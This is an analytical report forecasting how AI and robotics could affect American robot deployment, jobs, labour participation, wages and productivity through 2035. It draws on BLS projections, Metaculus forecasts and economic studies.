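Small differences in reliability greatly change how much human help a robot needs. Suppose a warehouse arm picks 600 items an hour and each failure takes a person one minute to fix. At 99 percent reliability, the arm needs six minutes of help an hour, so one person can look after ten arms at most. At 99.9 percent, the same person could look after a hundred. At home, the damage done by each mistake matters more. A robot that folds 95 percent of T-shirts correctly leaves its owner one or two to refold from a basket of 30, which is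 fine, but a robot that drops 5 percent of the plates is useless.

Robots are weakest at transfer, which means coping with objects and places that were not in their training data. Most demonstrations show a robot doing one task in the place where it practised. That is enough for a warehouse, where the owner can arrange everything around the machine. But homes and building sites keep changing, and few people would want a home robot that needed retraining to use a new pan.

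This also helps explain how a robot can impress in a demonstration with T-shirts and still fail at most household chores. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that humanoids fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks.

A robot can save people time even if it works slowly. It may take half an hour to fold laundry that a person could fold in five minutes, but the person can leave the house while it works.

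The review dates from February 2026, and robots have probably improved since. For instance, Vedomosti reports that a project using robots from the Chinese company Galbot in pharmacies has moved from a trial to everyday operation, though pharmacies are orderly places, with labelled boxes on fixed shelves.

### Will humanoids learn to use their hands?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoids will not become dexterous because their makers are collecting the wrong data. They train robots mostly on videos of people at work or recordings of remote-controlled robots, and neither captures much of what a hand feels. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, which people rely on to tighten their grip when something starts to slip. Brooks thinks machine learning worked for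 speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture the right signals, and he sees no similar tradition of capturing touch.

Developers of general-purpose robot models hope that broad training will overcome this. They first train a model on varied data and then adapt it to particular tasks, as developers do with language models. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with models trained for one task each, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task.

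Some results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Brooks's claim. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to insert and turn a key without force sensing. One of its models can also fold 50 items it has never seen, in a home that is new to it. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99 percent reliability.

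None of this shows that robots can come close to human hands in general. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably practised on that lock. CATL's figure is a company's claim about a single job. The Toyota trials show that broad training beats narrow training, but both kinds of model could still fall far short of a person. Amazon describes Vulcan, its highly reliable picking arm, as its first robot with a sense of touch, which fits Brooks's argument.

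Brooks could be right about the humanoids of 2025 but wrong about those of 2035, because engineers can add touch. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink has made over 15,000 robot hands and now offers one with touch sensors across its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. A good test would be to train two copies of a robot on the same tasks, one with touch and one without, and then give both unfamiliar objects. If touch made a large difference, developers would have to replace much of the data they have collected. If progress is slow, replacing it could take most of the years before 2035.

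### Robotaxis

Driving is the physical job in which AI has advanced furthest in public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) takes these figures from Waymo's own safety report, which covers five cities. There is less evidence on deaths alone, because human drivers in the United States cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

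Waymo's robotaxi business is less mature than its driving technology. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its best month there, but nearly half the miles its cars now drive in the state are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It also needs people to help cars remotely in difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain them (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*).

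Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it met the 2027 target and then expanded its fleet by 40 percent a year, it would have about 295,000 cars at the end of 2035, compared with the more than 280 million vehicles now on American roads, or roughly one in a thousand. But Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. At that rate, 295,000 cars would provide over five million rides a day. Robotaxis could therefore take a large share of taxi work in big cities long before most Americans stopped driving.

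### Labourers and movers

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on how the number of American labourers and movers will change from its 2025 level by 2027, 2030 and 2035. These people unload trucks, stack pallets and carry furniture, so robot makers see their work as an obvious market. Only 35 people had made forecasts by August 2026.

Their reasons differ mainly on timing. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky thinks the potential is almost unlimited but regards today's humanoids as experiments that are too slow, expensive, clumsy and energy-intensive. Yann Riviere adds that replacing seven million jobs would take a great many robots, however good they were.

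Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* lists factors behind its employment forecasts. Robots are not ready for mass deployment, which raises the forecast for 2030, but leasing could let many more firms use them, which lowers the forecast for 2035. The list also includes the Epoch AI review, which Riviere co-wrote, so the forecasts and the review are not independent evidence.

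If progress is slow, Metzger's prediction is the one most likely to fail. A general-purpose warehouse worker has to handle whatever comes off the truck, and robots mostly can't transfer their skills to unfamiliar items. Saloky's view fits the evidence from 2026 better, but it leaves open how many robots there will be in 2035.

### How many robots it would take

A fifth of seven million jobs is 1.4 million. The number of robots needed to do that much work depends on how fast they are and how long they run:

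robots = jobs × 40 / (robot's hours per week × robot's speed compared with a person)

Figure's parcel sorter works at about a quarter of human speed. If it ran for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, it would do as much work in a week as a person does in 35 hours. A person's working week is 40 hours, so 1.4 million jobs would take 1.6 million robots. With a two-hour battery, each robot would need about ten battery changes a day.

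By Counterpoint's count, makers will ship about 55,000 humanoids in 2026 if the fourth quarter resembles the third. The United States installed about 6 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, so a tenth of the humanoids, or 5,500, would be a generous estimate of its share. The table shows how fast shipments would have to grow every year from 2027 to 2035 for the total to reach the number required, assuming no robots wear out.

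| Robot | Robots for 1.4 million jobs | Yearly growth if US warehouses got every humanoid in the world | Yearly growth if they got a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 140 hours a week | 400,000 | None | 41% |
| Quarter speed, 140 hours a week | 1.6 million | 23% | 70% |
| Quarter speed, 40 hours a week | 5.6 million | 48% | 100% |

Growth of 70 percent a year would be much slower than in 2026, but it would have to last for nine years. By 2035, American firms would be buying about 670,000 humanoids a year, more than all the industrial robots the world installed in 2025. The starting figure of 5,500 is also too high, because most humanoids now greet visitors or generate data. If only 1,000 of them could do a labourer's work, shipments of such robots would have to more than double every year.

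Some analysts expect growth like that. Bank of America forecasts that 90,000 humanoids will ship in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to Reuters. If the second figure is for a single year, shipments would rise by about 90 percent a year. The 2026 forecast looks too high based on Counterpoint's count, because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter after about 16,000 in the third. It looks reasonable based on the Chinese industry body's count.

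American firms could afford 1.6 million robots over nine years if the robots saved enough wages. They would cost about $208 billion at Figure's price, or $32 billion at $20,000 each, the price of the American company 1X's home humanoid. Trade could be a bigger obstacle than cost. By one count, Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and tariffs or security rules could keep many of them out of the United States.

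Robots that aren't humanoid can also do this work. Stretch, a wheeled machine from Boston Dynamics, already unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. If worldwide sales of logistics robots kept growing at their recent 21 percent a year, suppliers would sell about 3.9 million between 2026 and 2035. A tenth of those would be 390,000, close to the number in the first row of the table. Most logistics robots only carry things, which saves workers a lot of walking but little lifting, so they would replace far fewer than 1.4 million workers. Even so, specialised machines may well reduce this kind of work more than humanoids do by 2035.

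Robots are unlikely to do a fifth of these jobs by 2035 if progress is slow. Buyers will not keep ordering 70 percent more humanoids every year unless they get much better at handling unfamiliar things. If shipments to American warehouses grew by about 40 percent a year from 5,500, the warehouses would have roughly 400,000 humanoids by 2035. Working at a quarter of human speed for 140 hours a week, these humanoids would do the work of about 350,000 people, or 5 percent of the seven million.

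### Factories, warehouses, roads and homes in 2035

Factories would have many more robots, most of them developed from today's robot arms. The number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled in seven years, and IFR expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 by 2029. If the number in use grew by 6 to 9 percent a year, it would reach 9 to 12 million in 2035. That growth would continue a long-standing trend and require no breakthrough. Humanoids might also carry parts and plug in cables in some car and electronics plants, but this is more of a guess because the evidence so far comes mostly from small trials and company claims.

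In a large new warehouse, carts would bring shelves to fixed arms that pick most of the goods, and machines would unload the containers. All of these machines are already in commercial use. How far they would spread is uncertain, but older and smaller warehouses would probably keep most of their staff. People would still load mixed trucks, handle awkward items and clear jams, sometimes next to a few slow humanoid robots.

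Robotaxis would be common in many large American cities. Their safety record and current number of rides support that forecast, but a fleet of around 300,000 is a guess that depends on regulators, winter weather and whether Waymo can reduce the miles its cars drive without passengers. Most people would still drive their own cars.

Building sites would change less, because the layout changes every day and the work combines heavy lifting with fine adjustment. Specialised machines already lay bricks and survey sites, and more firms would probably use them. No robot in the Epoch AI review could assemble unfamiliar furniture, so a robot is unlikely to be able to replace a pipe behind a wall in an old house by 2035. Plumbers and electricians therefore seem unlikely to lose their jobs to robots by then.

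Most homes would have a machine that cleans the floor, but not a robot that can do housework in general. Some households would own or rent a robot that folds laundry and tidies bedrooms, the two chores that robots have already done with some success in unfamiliar homes. The survey's slow scenario also includes dishwashing robots in some homes by 2030, which looks optimistic but could easily happen by 2035. People would probably still do the cooking. No robot in the review had made a pasta dish or a salad from start to finish, and a mistake with a hot pan is much more dangerous than a misfolded shirt.

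## Jobs and wages in 2035

If people, rather than robots, still do most physical work in 2035, the number of jobs will depend mainly on what happens to office work and on how many Americans want a job. The official projections of total employment deal almost entirely with the latter, so they are a useful baseline for a world in which AI changes little.

### The official baseline

In *Employment Projections* (August 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that the number of jobs will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is a rise of 3.5 percent, or about 49,000 jobs a month, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade.

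BLS starts with the labour force, which it expects to grow from 170.8 million to 176.3 million. It then assumes full employment in 2035, meaning that nearly everyone in the labour force has work, and estimates how much that economy would produce. Finally, it divides the jobs among about 300 industries and 800 occupations, mostly by extending past trends.

With this method, AI can't reduce total employment. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, BLS would project higher output and the same number of jobs. It says the projections describe what would happen under its assumptions and are not a forecast, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to work if technology advances much faster than in the past.

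AI can still change the mix of jobs. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS adjusts an occupation's projection for new technology only where it has convincing evidence, and that most of its AI-related changes concern computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. BLS projects that office and administrative support will lose the most jobs, 752,100, or 4 percent. Sales jobs will fall by 1.4 percent, while computer and mathematical jobs will grow by 7.3 percent because BLS expects firms to need people to build and run AI systems. Health care will grow fastest as the population ages, with 13.3 percent more support workers and 41 percent more nurse practitioners.

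BLS now also sorts occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much AI could do or speed up their tasks and how often people already use it for them. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five outside measures into four levels, from low to very high. The agency stresses that high exposure does not imply job losses. Three of the five measures cover only what AI could do as of mid-2023 or earlier, so they leave out coding agents.

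### How earlier projections fared

BLS's projections of total employment have often been wrong by a wide margin. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* shows that employment grew 12.9 percent from 2014 to 2024, compared with the 6.5 percent BLS had projected. According to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*, the economy had 158.6 million wage and salary jobs outside farming in 2024, 9.4 million more than projected.

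Earlier projections, by contrast, were too high. The yearly rates in BLS's *Industry Projections* imply that BLS expected employment to grow by about 17 percent between 2002 and 2012, but it grew by about 3 percent. The three other sets of projections that ended between 2014 and 2018 were also too high, though by less each time. BLS does not try to predict recessions, so a bad one near the end of the decade can leave its projection of total employment far too high.

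BLS did better on the direction of change, correctly projecting growth or decline for 86 percent of the major occupational groups, which corresponds to 19 of 22. Only four groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 18. BLS also did only slightly better than assuming that every occupation would keep its share of jobs. Its errors in the shares of the major groups added up to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 11.5 under that assumption.

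The BLS projections are therefore a decent guide to which kinds of work will grow, especially health care. But their total for 2035 could easily be off by several million jobs, even if AI had never existed.

### What Metaculus forecasters expect

In April 2026, Metaculus launched its questions about AI and American jobs, including the one on labourers and movers. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with strong records also publish their reasoning. At the launch, Metaculus reported that the forecasters expected total employment to fall by about 3 percent by 2035, while the BLS then projected a rise of about 3 percent. They expected the three most vulnerable occupations to shrink by an average of 17.2 percent and the three least vulnerable to grow by 4.6 percent.

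The forecasts have since become milder for the occupations at most risk. The medians for 18 October 2026 in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) now imply an average loss of 11.4 percent for the three weakest occupations and a gain of 7.1 percent for the three strongest. The median forecast for total employment, a fall of 3.3 percent, has hardly changed.

A 3.3 percent fall from 2025's 170.3 million jobs would leave 164.6 million in 2035, which is 5.7 million fewer than in 2025 and 11.6 million fewer than BLS projects. But the forecasters are very unsure. Their combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance that the change will be between a fall of 12.8 percent and a rise of 3.5 percent, so they see about one chance in four that employment will grow faster than BLS projects.

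The 11.6 million jobs are an unreliable measure of AI's effect, although Metaculus treats the official projections as a picture of a world with little or no AI. BLS assumes full employment in 2035, while the forecasters have to allow for a possible recession that year and may also expect less immigration. But most of them probably don't have a recession in mind, because they gave nearly the same answer, a fall of 3.1 percent, when Metaculus told them to assume that GDP was growing.

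Patrick Molgaard, one of the professionals, expects job losses to lag well behind AI's abilities. He points out that employment in photographic processing took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made the work nearly obsolete. At that pace, an occupation that AI could fully replace in 2030 would still have half its workers in 2035.

### The effect of ageing

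Even without AI, a smaller share of Americans will be in the labour force in 2035, almost entirely because the population is ageing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the participation rate will fall from 62.4 percent in 2025 to 61.1 percent in 2035.

The agency expects labor force participation to rise from 66.6 to 69.5 percent among people aged 55 to 64, from 26.7 to 29.1 percent among those aged 65 to 74, and from 8.5 to 10.1 percent among those aged 75 or over. Yet the rate for everyone aged 55 or over falls from 38.1 to 36.7 percent, because the baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, will be 71 to 89 in 2035, ages at which few people work.

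If the mix of ages among people over 55 stayed the same, their participation rate would rise by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Instead it is projected to fall by 1.4 points, so ageing within the group lowers it by about 3 to 4 points. Because people over 55 make up nearly two fifths of adults, this alone lowers the national rate by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The national rate is projected to fall by 1.3 points overall.

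The best evidence on how AI would add to this is the survey of economists described earlier, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Respondents forecast participation rates for the beginning of 2030 and 2050 under each scenario of AI progress. The 2035 figures in this table assume that participation changes at a constant rate between those dates.

| Participation rate | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
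|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 61.5% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Economists' forecast with no scenario assumed | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |
| Rapid AI progress | 59.3% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| BLS | – | 61.1% | – |

If AI progress is slow, economists expect almost the same participation rate in 2035 as BLS projects. It would fall by 1.5 points from its 2025 level, nearly all because of ageing. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall by 4.2 points. About a third of that drop would come from ageing and the other 2.7 points from faster AI progress. That 2.7 points is about 7.8 million people in a population of roughly 288 million adults.

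Karger and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for 2050 and attribute a loss of about 10 million workers to AI. They warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress would probably differ in other ways too. The comparison also assumes that AI takes no jobs in the slow scenario, although firms would still be adopting existing systems.

Forecasts of how ageing will affect labor force participation are less certain than they look. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation to average 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, nearly three points above the economists' forecast for slow AI progress. Past projections have missed in both directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a rate of 67.5 percent for 2010, but the actual rate was 64.7 percent (BLS 2016). More recently, participation held up better than projections implied, according to Equitable Growth's *The U.S. labor market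 keeps beating projections*, and by the third quarter of 2024 there were nearly 4.7 million more jobs than expected.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The overall job market shows no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month but had added an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That period ends in 2030, but unemployment has not begun to rise toward that range.

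The US labour force shrank by about a million people in the year to November, which economists mostly attribute to retirement and tighter immigration. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that some economists think the economy may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Slow job growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing people. AI has also created some manual work, since building data centres has helped construction firms and factories to hire.

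Young workers are the main exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 13 percent in the study's first version, in August 2025, and has widened steadily since. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

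The 19 percent gap measures how employment of young workers changed in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19 percent if exposed occupations lost 10 percent of their young workers while other occupations gained 11 percent. Many of the people missing from exposed jobs may have taken other ones.

Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab looked for a much broader change, a shift in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT came out. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, they found that the mix was broadly stable. Such measures typically give the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of the workforce while nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, the change would be 2 percent. Metaculus forecasters expect a total change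 of 7.8 percent between November 2022 and 2027, and 13.6 percent by 2030.

The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers. A 19 percent gap among them would equal about 0.6 percent of total employment, or roughly a million jobs. Normal changes in the mix of occupations could easily hide an effect of that size, especially if firms kept their older staff in the same occupations.

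Danish evidence is a more serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was not linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners directly, firms that used it should have cut back more than firms that did not.

The two results differ partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure an occupation's exposure to AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard measure a firm's adoption of it. Measures of exposure can also capture effects unrelated to AI. Programming is highly exposed, but technology companies also overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies in which the decline in young people's hiring began in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November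 that year, so AI can't explain why that decline began.

Adoption is also an imperfect measure, because AI can reduce hiring without making adopters look worse than other firms. For example, an employee may use a chatbot without the firm's knowledge, or a firm may stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work later. A firm without AI may also lose customers to one that has it, and then hire fewer people.

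The latest American figures somewhat strengthen the case that AI is a cause of the gap. The gap was still widening in June 2026, which interest rates and pandemic hiring don't explain well, though they might explain why it opened in 2022 and 2023. It seems more likely than not that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, but how much of the 19 percent it explains is unknown. Linking the ADP records to data on how intensively each firm uses AI would help answer that.

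Davis, whose work Karger and colleagues also summarise, found that employment in industries highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. In the first version of the Stanford study, wages in exposed jobs rose as employment fell. That would make sense if firms kept experienced staff and hired fewer beginners.

### Occupations after a stall

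Metaculus publishes forecasts for 15 occupations. The table shows some of them, with the range that contains the middle half of each forecast. The forecasts reflect the AI progress that forecasters expect, so most of the losses would probably be smaller if progress stalled.

| Occupation | Median change in employment, 2025 to 2035 | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Financial specialists | −12.9% | −31.6% to +3.7% |
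| Software developers | −11.0% | −31.1% to +6.2% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −10.3% | −27.2% to +2.1% |
| Designers | −7.2% | −23.2% to +7.5% |
| School teachers | −4.8% | −13.2% to +2.6% |
| Construction workers | −1.1% | −15.6% to +11.9% |
| Physicians | +6.0% | −2.8% to +15.8% |
| Registered nurses | +13.3% | +1.0% to +30.9% |

BLS and the Metaculus forecasters agree about health care but not about software. BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent, while the forecasters expect software developer jobs to fall by 11 percent. The BLS category also includes data scientists and support staff, but that can't explain the whole difference. BLS assumes that demand for software will grow faster than each programmer's output, and the forecasters assume that output will grow faster than demand.

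A stall would make the BLS view more likely to be right. Programmers would stop getting much faster each year, while firms would still want software to connect AI systems to their records and machines. By 2035 the number of developers might be close to today's, though the evidence would also fit a moderate rise or fall. Office support looks weaker, since BLS expects it to shrink by 4 percent even without any unusual acceleration. Existing AI systems are good at sorting messages and filling in forms, so a fall of 10 percent or more would not be surprising even after a stall.

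The survey of economists gives some reason to doubt that office work will collapse. The economists expected business and analytical jobs to rise from 20.4 percent of the labour force in 2025 to 21 percent in 2030, and to stay between 20 and 21 percent through 2050 even under rapid AI progress. They expected skilled trades and industrial work to shrink instead, which is hard to reconcile with how little robots can do so far.

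### Fewer places for beginners

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if firms hire fewer beginners. Suppose it has 100,000 workers, 4,000 of whom retire or leave each year, and firms normally replace them all with beginners. If firms hire a fifth fewer beginners, the occupation loses 800 jobs a year, or 7,200 (about 7 percent) after nine years. The 7,200 young people who would have filled those jobs have to find other careers.

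If firms cut office jobs because of AI after a stall, they would probably do it most often by leaving junior posts empty. Firms find this cheaper and easier than dismissing experienced people, who also have the knowledge to check AI's work. Beginners often do the simple, well-defined tasks that AI does best, such as first drafts and routine code.

Metaculus forecasters expect a large effect on graduates. Their median forecast is that unemployment among new graduates will rise from about 6 percent when the questions opened to 7.9 percent in 2027 and 11.8 percent in 2035. They also expect 44 percent of new graduates to be underemployed in 2027 and 55 percent in 2035, which usually means working in a job that does not require a degree.

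A stall might improve these odds. While AI keeps getting better, a firm that spends five years training a junior accountant may find that AI can do the senior job by the time she is ready for it. If AI stops improving, the firm knows it will still need senior accountants. But a trained accountant can leave for a competitor, so each firm would prefer that others did the training. Professions that require a period of supervised work, such as medicine, already have a way around this problem, but programming and marketing mostly don't.

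Entry-level hiring might fall until a few years after the stall begins and then partly recover, so someone who graduates in 2028 could have a harder time finding work than someone who graduates in 2035. This is only an informed guess, because nobody has yet seen how firms behave when they expect AI to stay as it is.

Older workers would be in a better position. Employers would need their judgment to check AI's output, and BLS already expects more people to work into their late sixties and seventies. But a 55-year-old whose employer closed would compete for fewer posts, possibly at much lower pay.

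### Pay

Metaculus forecasters expect the median hourly wage to be only 3.3 percent higher in 2035 than in 2025. This forecast is presumably adjusted for inflation, because average pay before inflation rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026 alone. The middle half of the forecast runs from a fall of 2.9 percent to a rise of 9.8 percent.

The wage forecasts are much higher for some of the occupations that the forecasters expect to shrink. The median wage is forecast to rise by 13.1 percent for software developers and by 10.5 percent for financial specialists. This could mean that AI makes the remaining workers more valuable. It could also be because there are fewer beginners, whose lower wages pull the median down. For example, if a firm has five programmers who earn $70,000, $90,000, $110,000, $130,000 and $150,000, and it doesn't replace the lowest-paid one when she leaves, the median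 rises by 9 percent, from $110,000 to $120,000, although nobody has had a raise.

The forecast for overall pay looks too low beside the other forecasts. Metaculus also forecasts a 29 percent rise in output per hour over the decade. Even if workers' share of national income fell by a tenth, average pay per hour would still rise by about 16 percent. The median could rise more slowly than the average if most of the gains went to the highest earners, but a rise of only 3 percent would require an extreme shift. Different people answered each question, and their answers need not be consistent, so the forecast is weak evidence of how pay would change after a stall.

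If workers' share of income stayed roughly stable, typical pay would grow about as fast as productivity. People whose jobs combine tasks AI does well with tasks it can't do might gain more, for the O-ring reasons explained earlier. Those left with only simple checking could lose. Beginners would have the least bargaining power, since many would be competing for fewer jobs.

### Whether the expected fall depends on progress

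Most of the expected 3 to 4 percent fall in employment depends on AI continuing to improve. Metaculus also asked how employment would change if AI benchmarks stagnated, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. The median forecast for 2035 in that case is a fall of 0.8 percent, or about 1.4 million jobs, compared with 3.3 percent in the main forecast. On these numbers, continued progress accounts for about three quarters of the expected loss.

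One professional forecaster expects existing AI to keep spreading and to eliminate some roles even if AI progress stalls. But the forecaster expects the effects to be widespread but small, and thinks the labour market should be able to absorb them.

The comparison is rough. Forty people answered the stagnation question and 53 answered the main one, so some of the difference could come from who took part. The middle half of the stagnation forecast runs from a fall of 6.5 percent to a rise of 4.3 percent, which overlaps heavily with the main forecast. The stagnation question also describes a stall at the 2026 level. If AI improved until 2029 and then stopped, firms would have much better systems, and the loss would probably be between 0.8 and 3.3 percent.

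If AI stagnates, the gap of 11.6 million jobs between the official BLS projection and the Metaculus forecast shrinks by only about 4.3 million, to about 7.3 million. Some of the remaining gap would come from firms adopting existing AI. The rest probably reflects recessions, immigration and BLS's assumption of full employment.

### Whether such a fall would still be ordinary

The United States has lost a larger share of its jobs before. Total employment fell from 150.3 million in 2007 to 141.9 million in 2010, a drop of 5.6 percent, and was back at 150.4 million by 2014, according to BLS. Even that slump passes the working test, because unemployment did not average 10 percent in any calendar year. A lasting loss would be different, because fewer jobs would have to support a growing population.

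The main Metaculus forecast easily meets two of the three conditions. Its medians for productivity, employment and hours together imply that GDP would grow by roughly 2 percent a year, well below the 4 percent limit, and most families would still live on wages. The third condition, on unemployment, would depend on how many people were looking for work.

The table shows what the unemployment rate would be in 2035 if employment changed by various amounts from its November 2026 level of about 163.6 million, which is close to the 2025 average. One column uses the labour force that BLS projects for 2035. The other assumes that the labour force stays at its November 2026 size, because immigration remains low or because people give up looking for work.

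| Change in employment, 2025 to 2035 | Unemployment with a labour force of 176.3 million | Unemployment with a labour force of 170.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| +3.5% (BLS) | 4% | Under 1%, which is unrealistic |
| −0.8% (Metaculus median if AI stagnates) | 8% | 5% |
| −3.3% (Metaculus median) | 10% | 7% |
| −6.5% (lower quartile if AI stagnates) | 13% | 10% |
| −12.8% (lower quartile, main forecast) | 19% | 16% |

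A fall of 3.3 percent is a borderline case. If the labour force grew as BLS expects and everyone kept looking for work, unemployment would be slightly over 10 percent, which would count as a failure. In practice, some people would retire early or stay at university, so the rate would more likely be between 7 and 10 percent. The forecasters seem to expect a weak job market. Their median for long-term unemployment in 2035 is 4.2 percent, which is higher than the total unemployment rate in November 2026 and about as high as long-term unemployment in 2010.

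If AI stagnates, an ordinary job market in 2035 becomes more likely but isn't guaranteed. In the median outcome, unemployment would be between 5 and 8 percent, which is uncomfortable at the upper end but familiar. In about a quarter of the stagnation forecast, however, employment falls by 6.5 percent or more, and unemployment would stay in that familiar range only if millions of people left the labour force.

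Job counts also leave out cuts in working hours. Metaculus forecasters expect the average working week to be nearly two hours, or about 5 percent, shorter by 2035. Combined with a 3.3 percent fall in employment, that would cut the total hours Americans work by about 8 percent. Workers might welcome shorter hours if hourly pay rose enough to make up for them, but it would be hidden unemployment if they wanted more hours and could not get them.

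An economy could also pass the test because people had given up on finding work. If ten million people stopped looking, the unemployment rate would still look healthy and most families might still have one wage. The participation rate among people aged 25 to 54 would reveal the problem, because few of them are retired or in full-time education. That rate was 80.9 percent in 2015, after a slow recovery from the financial crisis, and 83.6 percent in 2025. BLS expects it to be 82.9 percent in 2035. A rate well below 80.9 percent that year would suggest that the job market had changed in a way that ageing cannot explain, even if unemployment were 5 percent.

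## Economic growth and the AI investment boom after a stall

If Americans work fewer hours in 2035, output can grow only if each hour produces more. AI systems that had stopped improving could still raise output per hour as more firms adopted them. But investors would own data centres built for better systems that never came, and a crash could outweigh years of small gains.

### From saved time to growth

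Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth with a version of Hulten's theorem, which multiplies each saving by the share of the economy it applies to. The earlier example used this method, with a 25 percent saving on 10 percent of the economy raising output by about 2.5 percent.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known estimate in a 2024 working paper, which became *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his four inputs:

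- AI could help with tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP.
- Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6 percent of GDP.
- AI would cut the labour cost of each task by 27 percent.
- Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the value of the work, so the total cost of each task would fall by 14.4 percent.

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is the product of the four:

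0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which would add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. Statisticians often revise official GDP figures by more than that.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways it could matter. Faster research may be one of them. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour once, and growth returned to normal when everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, because the dynamo led to many further inventions and the microscope improved research itself.

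A stall would make AI more like the light bulb, which scientists keep using but which doesn't help them more each year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. They call this a lower bound, and the effect would have five more years to build up by 2035. Still, Acemoglu's method suits a stall better than it suits rapid progress, and his inputs are a bigger problem than his method.

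### What the evidence of 2026 changes

The 20 percent figure comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before coding agents existed. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect between 20 and 50 percent of work by 2030. Actual use was lower in late 2025, when people made significant use of Anthropic's Claude for tasks that fill about 14 percent of working time, counting assistance as half.

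The 23 percent comes from a study of image-recognition systems, which firms often had to build for one purpose. A single language model can do many tasks, and running it gets cheaper every year, so the share worth automating is probably higher now. But firms still have to adopt it, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the work it could do.

Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving has held up better. If a worker produces g times as much per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by 1 − 1/g. The 30 percent rise in software releases described earlier would cut that cost by 23 percent, and the 1.4-fold to twofold gains in METR's survey would cut it by 29 to 50 percent. Programming suits AI unusually well, so the average saving for all work could be lower.

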